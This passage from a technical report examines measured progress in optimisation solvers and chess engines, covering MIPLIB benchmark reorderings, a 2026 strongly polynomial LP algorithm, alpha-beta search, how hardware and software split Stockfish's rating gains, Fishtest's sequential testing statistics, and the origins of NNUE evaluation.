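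Reordering also makes tuning a solver to a public problem set less effective. Mittelmann shuffles the MIPLIB 2017 problems before running them, and changed the shuffle after a conference in October 2025. The table gives each solver's shifted geometric mean time and how many of the 240 problems it solved, with a limit of two hours per problem.

| Solver | 2023 | Late 2025 | Rerun with a new order |
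|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 82 s, 227 solved | – | – |
| COPT | 126 s, 212 solved | 133 s, 218 solved | 101 s, 219 solved |
| OptVerse | – | 117 s, 218 solved | 173 s, 210 solved |
| HiGHS | 720 s, 159 solved | 880 s, 157 solved | 743 s, 162 solved |
| SCIP | 888 s, 137 solved | 1,175 s, 128 solved | 1,003 s, 136 solved |

OptVerse was slightly faster than COPT before the change and 1.7 times slower after it. The other three solvers became faster, while OptVerse's average time rose by a factor of 1.48, equivalent to about two years of progress at 22 percent a year. The rerun may also have used newer versions of some solvers, so the new order may not explain all of the difference in times. But a benchmark result from one ordering can still mislead anyone trying to measure progress over a year or two.

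### Progress since 2020

The same table shows that HiGHS and SCIP solved about as many problems in the latest run as in 2023, and COPT solved seven more. The 2023 runs used a different machine, so comparing solve times would not isolate the speedup from software, but there is no sign of a large jump in recent years.

The difference between solvers of the same year is much larger. In 2023, Gurobi was almost nine times as fast as HiGHS, a gap equal to 11 years of progress at 22 percent a year. Much of a weaker solver's improvement is therefore likely to come from adopting methods that others already use.

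A recent example is cuOpt, NVIDIA's solver, which runs on graphics processors. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) reports how quickly solvers find good solutions to 233 MIPLIB problems, measured by the primal integral, where lower is better. Between two releases in early 2026, cuOpt's average on the same hardware fell from 0.0887 to 0.0426, about a twofold improvement from software. This is a vendor's figure, since GAMS makes the interface used to run cuOpt. The newer release was still well behind the average commercial solver, which scored 0.0132 according to Mittelmann.

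For LP, measured speed can still depend heavily on whether a study uses the best single solver or a virtual best solver. In mattmilten's *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, which recalculates the January 2026 results for finding a nearly optimal point, the virtual best solver took 31 percent as long as the fastest single solver. In the December 2025 results for finding an optimal corner, it took 87 percent as long. A study that used virtual best solvers would therefore rate LP software about three times as fast on the first task as one that used the leading solver, but only about 15 percent faster on the second.

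### The strongly polynomial LP algorithm of 2026

Advances in LP theory contributed little to the speedups since 2001. Koch and colleagues found limited theoretical progress over the two decades they studied, and attribute the ninefold LP speedup to better preprocessing, more efficient linear algebra and parallel code. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a paper, written by an internal AI model, that settled the main theoretical question about linear programming.

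Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, which includes the digits of every number. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that when the numbers have more digits, each arithmetic operation takes longer and the method may also need more operations. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit on the number of operations that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether one exists for linear programming was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of major open problems in mathematics. Faisal reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (2026) that the new algorithm is deterministic and that the paper runs to 58 pages, with key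 results checked in the proof assistant Lean.

Polynomial-time guarantees have been a poor guide to practical speed. The ellipsoid method has one but proved slow and numerically unstable, and Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, know of no widely used solver that includes it. The simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the set of allowed solutions, can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, but solvers have relied on it for decades. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 interior-point method had a polynomial-time guarantee and also performed well in practice, and the barrier methods in today's solvers descend from it.

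A companion paper released the same day disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path along the edges always connects any two corners. No version of the textbook simplex method can therefore run in polynomial time. Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. The smallest counterexample in the paper has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real simplex codes differ from the textbook method. They commonly change the limits in the problem very slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that simplex methods with such changes run in polynomial time.

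The strongly polynomial algorithm will probably have little immediate effect, for similar reasons. Most solvers store each number in a fixed 64 bits, so they rarely handle the very long numbers for which the new guarantee matters most. A polynomial limit can also allow far more steps than existing methods take on real problems. Developers could still turn ideas from the algorithm into faster code, as they did with Karmarkar's method.

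As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the algorithm in a solver. Four days after the algorithm's release, Kalai (2026) wrote in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that experts were discussing the new results by email and that the mathematician Jesús De Loera was planning an online seminar on them. A practical test would need to compare an implementation that handles rounding errors with existing simplex and barrier codes on a set such as Mittelmann's 65 linear programs.

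## Chess search, faster processors and the division of rating gains

A chess engine, like an integer programming solver, has to find the best option without examining every case. It discards moves using a comparison similar to the one in branch and bound, but it also has to account for the opponent's replies.

### Alpha-beta search on a small tree

Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The engine searches no further and scores each of the nine resulting positions, with higher scores better for White.

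| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, 6, 7 | 2 |
| C | 1, 8, 9 | 1 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so White's best move is A. Alpha-beta search finds this without scoring all nine positions. It examines A first and learns that White can get 3. It then sees that Black's first reply to B leads to a score of 2. B can't be worth more than 2, so the engine skips the other two replies. It rejects C after one reply for the same reason. The engine has scored five positions, and the result is the same as that of a full search. (Alpha is the score that White can already count on, and beta is the equivalent for Black.)

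The saving depends on the order in which the engine tries the moves. If it tries C, then B, then A, it has to score all nine positions. With the best possible order, a search of six half-moves with 35 moves per position scores 85,749 positions instead of 1.8 billion. Each extra half-move then multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 35. According to Grace, David Levy and Monroe Newborn estimated in 1991 that an engine needs six times the speed to look one half-move deeper.

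### Ordering, remembering and skipping moves

Engines get a good move order mainly from iterative deepening. The engine searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that looked best in the previous search. The shallow searches take little time. If each level takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier searches together add only about 20 percent to the time of the last one.

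A transposition table stores the results for positions that the engine has already searched. Two unrelated moves by White and two by Black can be played in four orders, all leading to the same position. With the table, the engine searches that position only once. The table also records the best move found there, which improves move ordering in the next, deeper search.

Two other techniques save more work but can make the engine miss a good move. Null-move pruning lets a player pass instead of moving, then searches the position less deeply than usual. Passing is nearly always worse than moving, so if the player still stands so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine stops searching it. The method fails in zugzwang, which occurs mostly in endgames, because every legal move is then worse than passing.

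With late-move reductions, the engine searches moves near the end of the ordered list less deeply, and searches a move again at full depth only if it turns out better than expected. If each extra level multiplies the work by six, searching 30 such moves two levels less deeply takes less work than searching one of them at full depth.

Modern engines use these shortcuts so heavily that their nominal depth is not comparable with that of older programs. rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a collection of engine tests from about 2018, matched Stockfish 8 against ProDeo, an engine of older design, at equal search depths. ProDeo scored 90 percent or more at depths of three to five. Stockfish took the lead only at depth ten, and at depth twelve ProDeo scored 30 percent. Stockfish overlooks a lot in a shallow search, but skipping moves saves enough time for it to search much deeper in a real game.

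### Deep Blue and a home computer from 1994

IBM's Deep Blue relied instead on special hardware. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. The machine had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, put its speed at 200 million positions per second. That is about 1,600 times the speed of Stockfish 8 on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999.

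Deep Blue's team designed the machine assuming that ten times the speed would add 200 rating points. Its chips generated moves and evaluated positions in circuits, so nobody can run the same program on an ordinary computer to measure the hardware's contribution. Running a newer engine on an old computer gives an indirect estimate of that contribution.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, on a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994. The estimate came from 10,000 simulated matches in which Stockfish played older engines and slower copies of itself. hippke then used published benchmarks to match each reduced speed to an older processor. On this estimate, a desktop computer with better software could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

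The estimate compares an engine's rating with a person's, although the two ratings come from different pools of players. The Stockfish developers consider it almost impossible to rate their engine on a human scale, because a person would need at least a few draws and wins against it. hippke also kept the memory constant, which may have given the simulated 486 more memory than a real one had. However, a version of Stockfish rewritten for a 486 would probably run faster than the unchanged program.

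### What a doubling of speed is worth

To divide a rating gain between hardware and software, researchers need to know how many points faster hardware adds to a fixed program. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the chess machine Belle, tested this in the late 1970s by having versions of Belle that searched to different depths play each other. A version that looked three half-moves ahead scored 4 out of 20 against one that looked four ahead, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 points. Grace gives the overall result as around 200 points per extra half-move between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above 2,000. If each extra half-move takes six times the work, 200 points per half-move is about 77 points per doubling of speed.

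To support the figure of 200, Levy and Newborn argued that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each level of search that faster hardware added. Grace objects that this would mean better software contributed nothing to the gains over those eleven years, which seems implausible.

Later experiments cover a much wider range of speeds. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8 and compared the results with a similar experiment on Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013. The table shows the rating points gained from each doubling.

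| Positions per move before doubling (approximate) | Houdini 3 | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 303 | – |
| 4,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 8,000 | 237 | 201 |
| 16,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 32,000 | 179 | 86 |
| 64,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 128,000 | 136 | 53 |
| 256,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 512,000 | 115 | 108 |
| 1 million | 93 | 35 |
| 2 million | 79 | 28 |
| 4 million | – | 20 |
| 8 million | – | 14 |

The rating gain from a doubling falls from over 300 points to 79 for Houdini and to 14 for Stockfish. The Stockfish figures are noisy. The 14-point figure comes from 100 games, and if two-thirds of those were draws, its margin of error is about 40 points either way. The figures for the slower steps also fluctuate, even though they come from up to 1,000 games each.

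The gain from doubling search time clearly shrinks as the time limit grows, but by how much is uncertain. In a test on rebel13.nl, one copy of Stockfish 9 had twice as much time as another. The extra time added 109 points when the copy with less time had 15 seconds for 40 moves, and 45 points when it had 20 minutes. Even the smaller gain is about three times the 14 points in hippke's last step, though this result also rests on only 100 games.

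Draws explain part of the decline. In the Stockfish 9 matches, the share of draws rose from 55 percent at the fastest setting to 67 percent at the slowest. John Kominek made the same point in November 2025 in the TalkChess forum discussion *The future of computer chess*. Chess games are short, so once two engines make only about one mistake per thousand moves, most of their games are drawn and further improvement barely shows in the results.

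The value of a doubling also depends on the program, and newer versions of Stockfish gain more from one than older versions do, at least at some speeds. Kominek tested five versions with a fixed number of positions per move. The largest gain from any doubling was 100 points for version 1.31, 150 for version 5, 229 for version 11 and 319 for version 16. Version 16 gained the most at very low speeds.

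A constant conversion between rating points and speed is therefore unreliable. Erdil and colleagues equate 99 rating points with one doubling of speed for Stockfish. But the last four doublings in the Stockfish 8 column add only 97 points in total, so at this rate a 16-fold speedup would be counted as roughly a twofold one.

The new measurements also led hippke to conclude that a home computer could first have matched Kasparov in 1997 rather than 1994. The published figures don't clearly support the change. By interpolation, Stockfish 8 reaches 2,850 points at about 83,000 positions per move. According to the same post, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examines 6,200 positions per second, so it would need about 13 seconds to examine that many. Tournament players have about three minutes per move, which suggests a date earlier than 1997. The mismatch between human and engine ratings could shift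 the date by several years in either direction.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

In an experiment by hippke, the 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version. Processors became about 8 times faster over the same period, partly because of additional cores. The Intel i7-4770K, a good desktop processor of 2013, ran Stockfish at 10 million positions per second, and the AMD 5950X of 2021 ran it at 78 million.

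Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing added 189 rating points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on the Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL), which tests many engines against one another, and 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests. Dividing 189 by each gap gives 50 and 30 percent, so hippke concluded that 30 to 50 percent of the progress came from computing and the rest from algorithms.

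This calculation seems to use the wrong total. The CCRL adjusts its time limits so that all engines play as if on the same processor, and the Stockfish team also compares versions on equal hardware. Both gaps therefore appear to measure the software gain alone. The total gain in each case would then be the gap plus the 189 points from hardware.

| | Gap of 379 points | Gap of 631 points |
|---|---|---|
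| hippke's share for hardware | 189/379 = 50% | 189/631 = 30% |
| Share of the combined gain | 189/568 = 33% | 189/820 = 23% |

The speed ratios give another estimate that does not depend on ratings. Hardware contributed a factor of 8, or three doublings, and software a factor of 32, or five doublings, so hardware supplied 38 percent of the eight doublings. All three estimates give software the larger share over these eight years.

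The rating figures are also hard to reconcile with the factor of 32, which is five doublings. The first three doublings added 189 points, or 63 each. The other two would have to add 221 each to close a gap of 631 points, or 95 each to close the smaller gap, although each doubling usually adds less as speed increases. The ratio of 32, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35, therefore seems a better measure than either gap. But hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less, and assumed that the result would hold for slower ones.

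In more recent ratings, Stockfish's gains depend on the time limit. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates each version of the engine at three time limits. Between version 13 and version 18, released in January 2026, Stockfish gained 190 points in short games, 93 in long ones and 125 in very long ones. If hardware added the same number of points at each time limit, software's share would be largest in the short games.

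### Why playing against older versions inflates the gap

The Stockfish team's gap of 631 points implies that version 13 should score 97 percent against version 3, while the CCRL's gap of 379 points implies 90 percent. Engine developers have long known that matches between versions of one engine exaggerate its progress, probably because the versions are so similar.

If a new version of an engine differs from the old one only in searching slightly deeper, both evaluate positions in the same way. The new version finds almost everything the old one finds and a little more, so it wins most of the decisive games between them. The same improvement changes fewer results against an unrelated engine, which has other strengths and weaknesses, because differences that the deeper search does not affect decide many of those games.

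The way changes to Stockfish are selected probably adds to the effect. The team accepts most changes because they do well in games against the current version, so it tends to keep those that work best against a very similar engine.

The experiments on doubling speed have the same problem, because in most of them an engine plays a slower copy of itself. A doubling would probably be worth less against a variety of opponents than the tables suggest. The 189 points from hippke also come from games between Stockfish versions, so dividing them by the CCRL's gap combines an inflated figure with an uninflated one. The 631-point gap is more consistent and puts hardware's share at 23 percent, well below the 38 percent from speed ratios.

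### Fritz, Rebel and Fruit

Comparisons over longer periods depend more on the level of play at which researchers measure the software gain. Christiano used hippke's data to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship. He chose a version of Stockfish that predates neural evaluation to exclude the compute used to develop that evaluation. Modern software could have won the championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing Fritz used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, software's share of the combined gain is at most 36 percent.

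Christiano noted that the answer reverses when the target is the 2015 level of play, because old programs gain so little from extra speed at that level that hardware alone could hardly get them there. The ratio at the 1995 level would also be much more extreme with Deep Blue as the starting point, because it used far more computing than Fritz.

The gain at the modern level is hard to measure for programs this old. hippke matched Rebel 6, a strong 1990s engine, against Stockfish on a modern machine. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match could not show how far behind Rebel was.

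A test with a later engine gives a lower limit on software's share of the progress. A 2025 exchange in the TalkChess discussion describes a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from June 2005, and an April 2020 version of Stockfish without neural evaluation. Both ran on the same modern hardware, and Stockfish won easily even though Fruit had 1,000 times as much time. A participant with the username syzygy estimated that single-core speed improved less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020. If both figures are right, software contributed at least three-quarters of the progress at that level, again on a logarithmic scale.

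Another participant, Christopher Whittington, objected that the newer program benefits from having much more memory, so part of its advantage comes from hardware. syzygy, who recalled having 2 GB of memory in 2005, replied that 512 MB should be plenty for such fast games. hippke estimates that the amount of memory for the transposition table changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points, which supports syzygy's reply. Whittington's objection is stronger for the home computers of the 1980s, which had too little memory for many modern techniques.

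The factor of 50 over about 21 years means that software halved the computing needed every 3.7 years, compared with every 1.5 years for a factor of 1,000 over 15 years. The difference seems to come from software being adapted to bigger computers, but it could also come from the choice of programs or from faster progress after 2005.

### Regressions that credit software to hardware

Thompson and colleagues estimated the contribution of hardware from historical records instead of matches, using ratings and speeds for 31 chess programs between 1957 and 2019. On average, programs with ten times the computing power were rated 242 points higher, which is 73 points per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings, and Thompson and colleagues attributed the other 12 percent to factors such as algorithms. For Go, 104 observations since 1990 gave almost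 the same increase, 246 points for ten times the computing power, but computing power accounted for only 49 percent of the variation.

The 88 percent does not show that hardware caused 88 percent of the progress, because software improved over the same years and the regression includes only computing power. Suppose that ten times the speed adds 150 points to any program, and that better software adds 13 points a year. Computing power in chess grew by 38 percent a year, so it takes about seven years to grow tenfold. Software adds 91 points in that time, so the regression would give 241 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with an almost perfect fit, even though 91 of those points came from software.

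Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing experiments in these fields that show more computing power improves performance. These experiments show that hardware helps, but not that a tenfold increase is worth 242 points by itself. Thompson and colleagues also say their result includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra computing power, which makes it closer to a joint estimate for hardware and software.

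Rating lists have a similar problem when the hardware changes along with the programs. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated engines since 1984, and its best ratings rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. Nearly all the progress on its list between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. Grace found that the SSDF had just moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz processor to a 2.4 GHz one with four cores, and that Rybka 3 overtook Rybka 2.3.1 at the same time.

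Grace separated the causes by comparing the SSDF list with lists from the CCRL and another testing group, neither of which had changed its hardware. Both also recorded large jumps when Rybka 3 arrived, so much of the improvement came from software. The SSDF's jump was about 120 points larger. That was also the average gain for programs on the SSDF list, so Grace attributed the difference to the new hardware. AI Impacts calculated that the whole jump equalled about four years of progress at the usual rate.

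According to *The New Chess World Champion*, part of Rybka 3's improvement came from field tests in which Larry Kaufman tuned the engine's evaluation of positions. Kominek describes hardware and software in chess as a "causal loop" whose parts nobody can fully separate.

In a later post in the same discussion, Kominek adds that the Stockfish team develops its engine on what is effectively a supercomputer, although most people run it on desktops, laptops and phones. Even a perfect division of the rating gains would leave out the computing used in development, because it changes neither the speed of the user's machine nor the engine's thinking time.

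## How Stockfish tests changes on volunteers' computers

Most of the games that test changes to Stockfish run on Fishtest, a distributed system that Gary Linscott built in early 2013. Volunteers install a small program called a worker, which downloads a set of chess openings and the source code of two versions of Stockfish, the current one and one with a proposed change. According to Fishtest's documentation, the worker compiles both versions, plays them against each other in the background and uploads the results. The server compares each worker's results with the average to find faulty machines.

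By November 2026, volunteers' computers had played over 10.3 billion games, using more than 20,900 years of processor time, or about 64 seconds per game. The Chess Programming Wiki listed 2,226 testers and 363 developers in July 2024, roughly twice as many of each as in June 2018.

### One change from submission to merging

On 28 February 2026, Stockfish adopted a change by Ryan Hirsch titled "More NMP when improving". NMP is null-move pruning, a shortcut in which the engine lets a player pass and then searches less deeply. The change makes the engine use this shortcut more when the player's position has been getting better.

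Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, describes how to test a change. The developer copies the source code, makes one small change and submits it to Fishtest with a short description. In the first test, each engine has 10 seconds for the whole game plus 0.1 seconds per move. If the change passes, the developer starts a second test with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. If it passes again, the developer asks the maintainers to merge it. They can still refuse, especially if the change complicates the code for little benefit.

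Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) reproduces the results for Hirsch's change. The last two rows follow from the wins and losses.

| | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 89,472 | 95,880 |
| Wins | 23,291 | 24,537 |
| Losses | 22,895 | 24,098 |
| Draws | 43,286 | 47,245 |
| Score | 50.22% | 50.23% |
| Estimated gain in rating points | 1.5 | 1.6 |

According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, four short games take about 2 minutes on one processor core, and four long games take about 12. At those rates, Hirsch's change needed 31 days of processor time for the short test and 200 for the long one. The Stockfish team reports that Fishtest can use tens of thousands of cores. On 10,000 cores, both tests together would take just over half an hour.

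Human review catches some mistakes that the test games cannot. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) records that the maintainers reversed a change in May 2026 after finding that the two tests cited for it had run on different code. The merged code had failed a short test meant to show that it did no harm.

### When to stop playing

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which decides after each batch of games whether to continue. The test compares two hypotheses, H0 and H1. In the short test, H0 is that the change is worth nothing, and H1 is that it is worth a small, specified amount. The server calculates the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), the logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under H1 than under H0. The change passes if the LLR reaches an upper bound and fails if it reaches a lower one. For a 5 percent risk of passing a change when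 H0 is true and a 5 percent risk of rejecting it when H1 is true, the bounds are

±ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ±2.94

Fishtest uses normalized Elo for its two hypotheses, which measures an engine's advantage relative to the random variation in results. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the expected length of a test then depends only on the hypotheses, not on the draw rate or openings. The short test compares 0 with 2 normalized points, and the long test compares 0.5 with 2.5. In Hirsch's short test, two normalized points were about one ordinary rating point.

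If t is the measured advantage per game in standard deviations, and t0 and t1 are its values under H0 and H1, then after N games

LLR ≈ N × (t1 − t0) × (2t − t0 − t1) / 2

One normalized point is 0.00288 standard deviations, so in the short test t0 is 0 and t1 is two points, or 0.00576. Hirsch's version scored 0.00221 above one half with a standard deviation of 0.2575, so t is 0.00859. For 89,472 games, the formula gives 2.94, the value at which the server stopped the test.

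A test ends quickly when the change has a large effect. In the forum discussion *sprt and margin of error*, Larry Kaufman reported a match between two copies of the engine Komodo, one searching eight half-moves deep and the other seven. Using Fishtest's settings at the time, the test stopped after 273 games, with 149 wins and 30 losses for the deeper search. Small effects take longer to test. A change in May 2026 had a margin of wins over losses that corresponds to about 0.7 rating points, and its short test alone needed 434,784 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026).

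The error rates hold only if developers follow the rules. They must let each test finish, because stopping whenever the results look good lets through too many useless changes. They should also try an idea no more than four or five times, because a worthless change has a 5 percent chance of passing one short test but a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of five.

### What certainty costs

Suppose the developers instead fixed the number of games in advance, and wanted to detect a gain of 2 points with a 5 percent risk of error each way. If half the games are draws, the standard deviation of one result is √0.125, or 0.354. A gain of 2 points raises the expected score by 0.00288. Keeping both risks at 5 percent requires this difference to be 3.29 times the standard error of the average score, so the number of games is

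N = (3.29 × 0.354 / 0.00288)² ≈ 163,000

The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 650,000 games. The next table shows how much sequential and paired testing reduce the number of games if the change gains exactly 0 or 2 points.

| Test for a 2-point gain | Games needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed length, counting single games | 163,000 |
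| Sequential, counting single games | 80,000 on average |
| Sequential, counting pairs | 40,000 on average |

A change worth 1 point takes longer, about 65,000 games on average in the paired test, because the results favour neither hypothesis.

In paired testing, the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, and the server counts the two games as one result. If White wins every game from a certain opening, each engine gets one win and one loss. These would look like random variation in the engine's performance if the games were counted singly, but as a pair they always make a 1–1 tie and add no noise. In Hirsch's short test, the variance calculated from pairs was 51 percent of that calculated from single games, and in the long test it was 44 percent.

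Strong engines draw too often from balanced openings. According to the FAQ, openings that favour one side work "definitely better", and pairing the games keeps them fair because each engine gets the favoured side once. In long games between versions 17 and 14, listed in Stockfish's *Useful data*, 62 percent of pairs from ordinary three-move openings ended level, compared with only 15 percent from unbalanced openings, so many more of the unbalanced pairs helped to show which version was stronger.

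Fishtest's developers have used these savings to look for smaller gains. Their short test distinguishes a gain of 0 from a gain of about 1 ordinary point. It takes about 160,000 games on average when the true gain is at either end of that range, and 260,000 when it is in the middle. In long games, a 1 percent speedup adds about 1.43 points, so Fishtest can detect changes equivalent to a speedup of less than 1 percent.

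That figure also seems to be the source of the constant 143 that *Estimating Idea Production* uses to convert rating points to speed. Stockfish recommends the figure only for speedups below about 5 percent, but Erdil and colleagues apply it to gains accumulated over many versions.

### Progress before and after Fishtest

Stockfish gained 120 points in the 12 months after Fishtest began and reached the top of the major rating lists. Before 2007, the best engines on the SSDF list had gained about 50 points a year, less than half as much. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different pools of opponents, and the SSDF figure covers many engines and includes gains from faster hardware.

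Stockfish did not keep up that pace. From version 7 in January 2016 to version 11 in January 2020, it gained 207 to 242 points in the team's own measurements, depending on the openings, or 52 to 60 points a year. Version 12, which introduced neural evaluation, then added at least 174 points. The team put the average for the five years to version 14 at about 80 points a year.

The Stockfish team reported gains of up to 46 Elo points for version 17 over version 16, up to 46 for version 18 in January 2026 and up to 44 for version 19 in September 2026. These gains come from matches against the previous version, and such matches tend to exaggerate progress.

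Fishtest also let anyone see the changes under test and submit their own, as the programmer lucasart pointed out in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, a 2013 TalkChess discussion. lucasart hoped this would attract more talented people. The faster progress of the first year could therefore have come from more ideas as well as more testing. Later gains also came partly from neural evaluation and the use of training data from another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

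The project's tests also favour changes that help in longer games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1832* (2025) records that the maintainers removed a recently accepted change because it did not seem to help at longer time limits. They confirmed this with more than 320,000 additional games. Version 14 needs about 6 times as much time to match version 17 in short games, but about 16 times as much in long ones. The second figure is extrapolated, because the longest published match gave version 14 only 8 times as much time, and it still lost. The software gain is therefore nearly three times as large in long games, which looks like adaptation to faster machines. But hippke found little sign of such adaptation between the 2013 and 2021 versions.

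### Cheap ideas or expensive tests?

Robert Houdart, the author of the rival engine Houdini, argued in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* that the real challenge was designing and implementing ideas. Testing was "a necessary evil" that anyone could afford, since two inexpensive servers could play 100,000 games a day. On this view, Stockfish advances through small ideas that take almost no effort to think of, and the volunteers' computers only filter out the ones that don't work.

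Houdart's figures assume very fast games. To play 100,000 games a day, two of the eight-core servers he had in mind would have to finish each game in about 14 seconds of processor time. At Fishtest's time limits, and with cores as fast as those in the volunteers' machines, the two servers would need two weeks to test Hirsch's change.

Testing changes that end up rejected adds greatly to the processor time required. For version 15, released in 2022, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or 1.5 percent. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in the year before the release. At 64 seconds per game, that is about 2,000 years of processor time, or 10 years for each change kept. Houdart's two servers would have needed more than 120 years to play the same games. If each of the 200 changes took as many games as Hirsch's, those tests made up only 4 percent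 of the billion games. Most of the rest were presumably played to test changes that the team rejected, though some were for tuning and measuring overall progress.

Those rejections were necessary because many changes would have passed a short test by luck alone. If all 13,000 changes had been worth exactly nothing, about 650 would still have passed it, more than three times the number the team kept. A worthless change has a 1.2 percent chance of passing the long test, so only about 8 of the 650 would have passed that too.

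The 1.5 percent is only a rough measure of how often developers have good ideas. Developers can submit changes easily, so they have reason to try doubtful ones and several variants of the same idea. If Fishtest limited submissions, they would choose more carefully and a larger share would probably pass. The 200 also include changes that simplify the code, which Fishtest accepts if they do not appear to weaken the engine by much.

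This helps to explain why version 15 was only 36 points stronger than version 14, an average of 0.18 points per change kept, even though Hirsch's change alone appeared to add about 1.5. Estimates for changes that pass are also too high on average, because good luck helps a change pass. According to the FAQ, measured progress between versions is typically less than the sum of the individual estimates.

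Even so, the second reading, that the computing used for tests is a main input, fits Stockfish's recent progress better, because without that computing the developers could not tell most of these gains from noise. With a hundredth of the games, they could reliably detect only gains about ten times as large, or roughly 10 points instead of 1. They would have to merge small changes on judgement alone, and the rejection rate suggests that their judgement is often wrong. They could still confirm large gains like that of version 12 with a few hundred games, although training that version's neural network also took computing.

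Houdart's view fits younger engines better, since they can still make large gains. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends testing a gain of 0 against 10 points for most engines, 0 against 5 for the top 200 and 0 against 3 for the top 30. On the same scale, a test of 0 against 10 takes about one twenty-fifth as many games as Stockfish's test of 0 against 2. In an example from another guide, also titled *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a change worth about 14 points passed after 4,186 games, which would take about a day and a half on one core at Fishtest's rate for short games.

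Erdil and colleagues measure research effort by the volume of testing, which can rise because developers have more ideas or because volunteers donate more processors. Stockfish has gained both since 2013, so testing volume cannot separate the contribution of ideas to its progress from that of computing. A better estimate would come from sorting the accepted changes by how much strength each added and calculating what share of the total gain came from those that a single computer could have confirmed.

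## Neural evaluation on ordinary processors in shogi and chess

Stockfish 12, released in 2020, improved more on its predecessor than any later version has. It was the first version to evaluate positions with a neural network instead of relying only on hand-written rules.

Neural networks fit badly with alpha-beta search, which needs a huge number of evaluations. With its hand-written rules, Stockfish evaluated about 100 million positions per second, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021). Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with a much larger neural network, evaluated about 40,000. Slowing an alpha-beta engine by that factor of 2,500 would reduce its search depth by more than four half-moves, assuming each additional half-move multiplies the work by six. Graphics processors (GPUs) can speed up large networks, but they work best on many positions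 at once. Alpha-beta search uses each result to decide which position to examine next, so it rarely has a large batch ready.

### Yu Nasu's shogi network

The solution came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. In *EUNN*, Nasu (2018) described an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE (the initials in reverse), which evaluates one position at a time on an ordinary processor.

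Most strong shogi engines of the time used a linear evaluation, which added up a learned weight for each arrangement of three pieces on the board. After a move, the engine only had to change the part of the sum that involved the moved piece. But a linear sum gives an arrangement the same weight in every position, even if it is valuable in one and useless in another. Nasu's network can account for this difference while keeping the fast updates.

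Each of the network's inputs is 1 if a particular combination holds, such as "my king is on this square and my knight is on that one", and 0 otherwise. The inputs form two lists, one for each player's king. Each piece other than the kings sets exactly one input in each list to 1, so only a few dozen inputs per list are 1 at any time.

In the first layer, every input has a column of 256 weights. The engine adds up the columns of the inputs that are 1, plus a fixed column, which gives 256 numbers for each king. After a move it does not repeat the whole sum:

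new sum = old sum − columns of inputs that became 0 + columns of inputs that became 1

The engine then joins the two sets of 256 numbers, starting with the set for the player whose turn it is, and limits each number to the range from 0 to 1. Three small layers turn these 512 numbers into 32, then another 32, and finally a single score. The engine has to recalculate these layers for every position.

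Nasu also designed the network for vector instructions, which apply the same operation to several numbers at once. The first layer uses 16-bit integers and the later ones use 8-bit integers, because a processor can handle more numbers per instruction when each one is short. The network also stores each column of 256 weights in one block of memory, whereas the linear evaluation spent most of its time fetching weights from scattered places.

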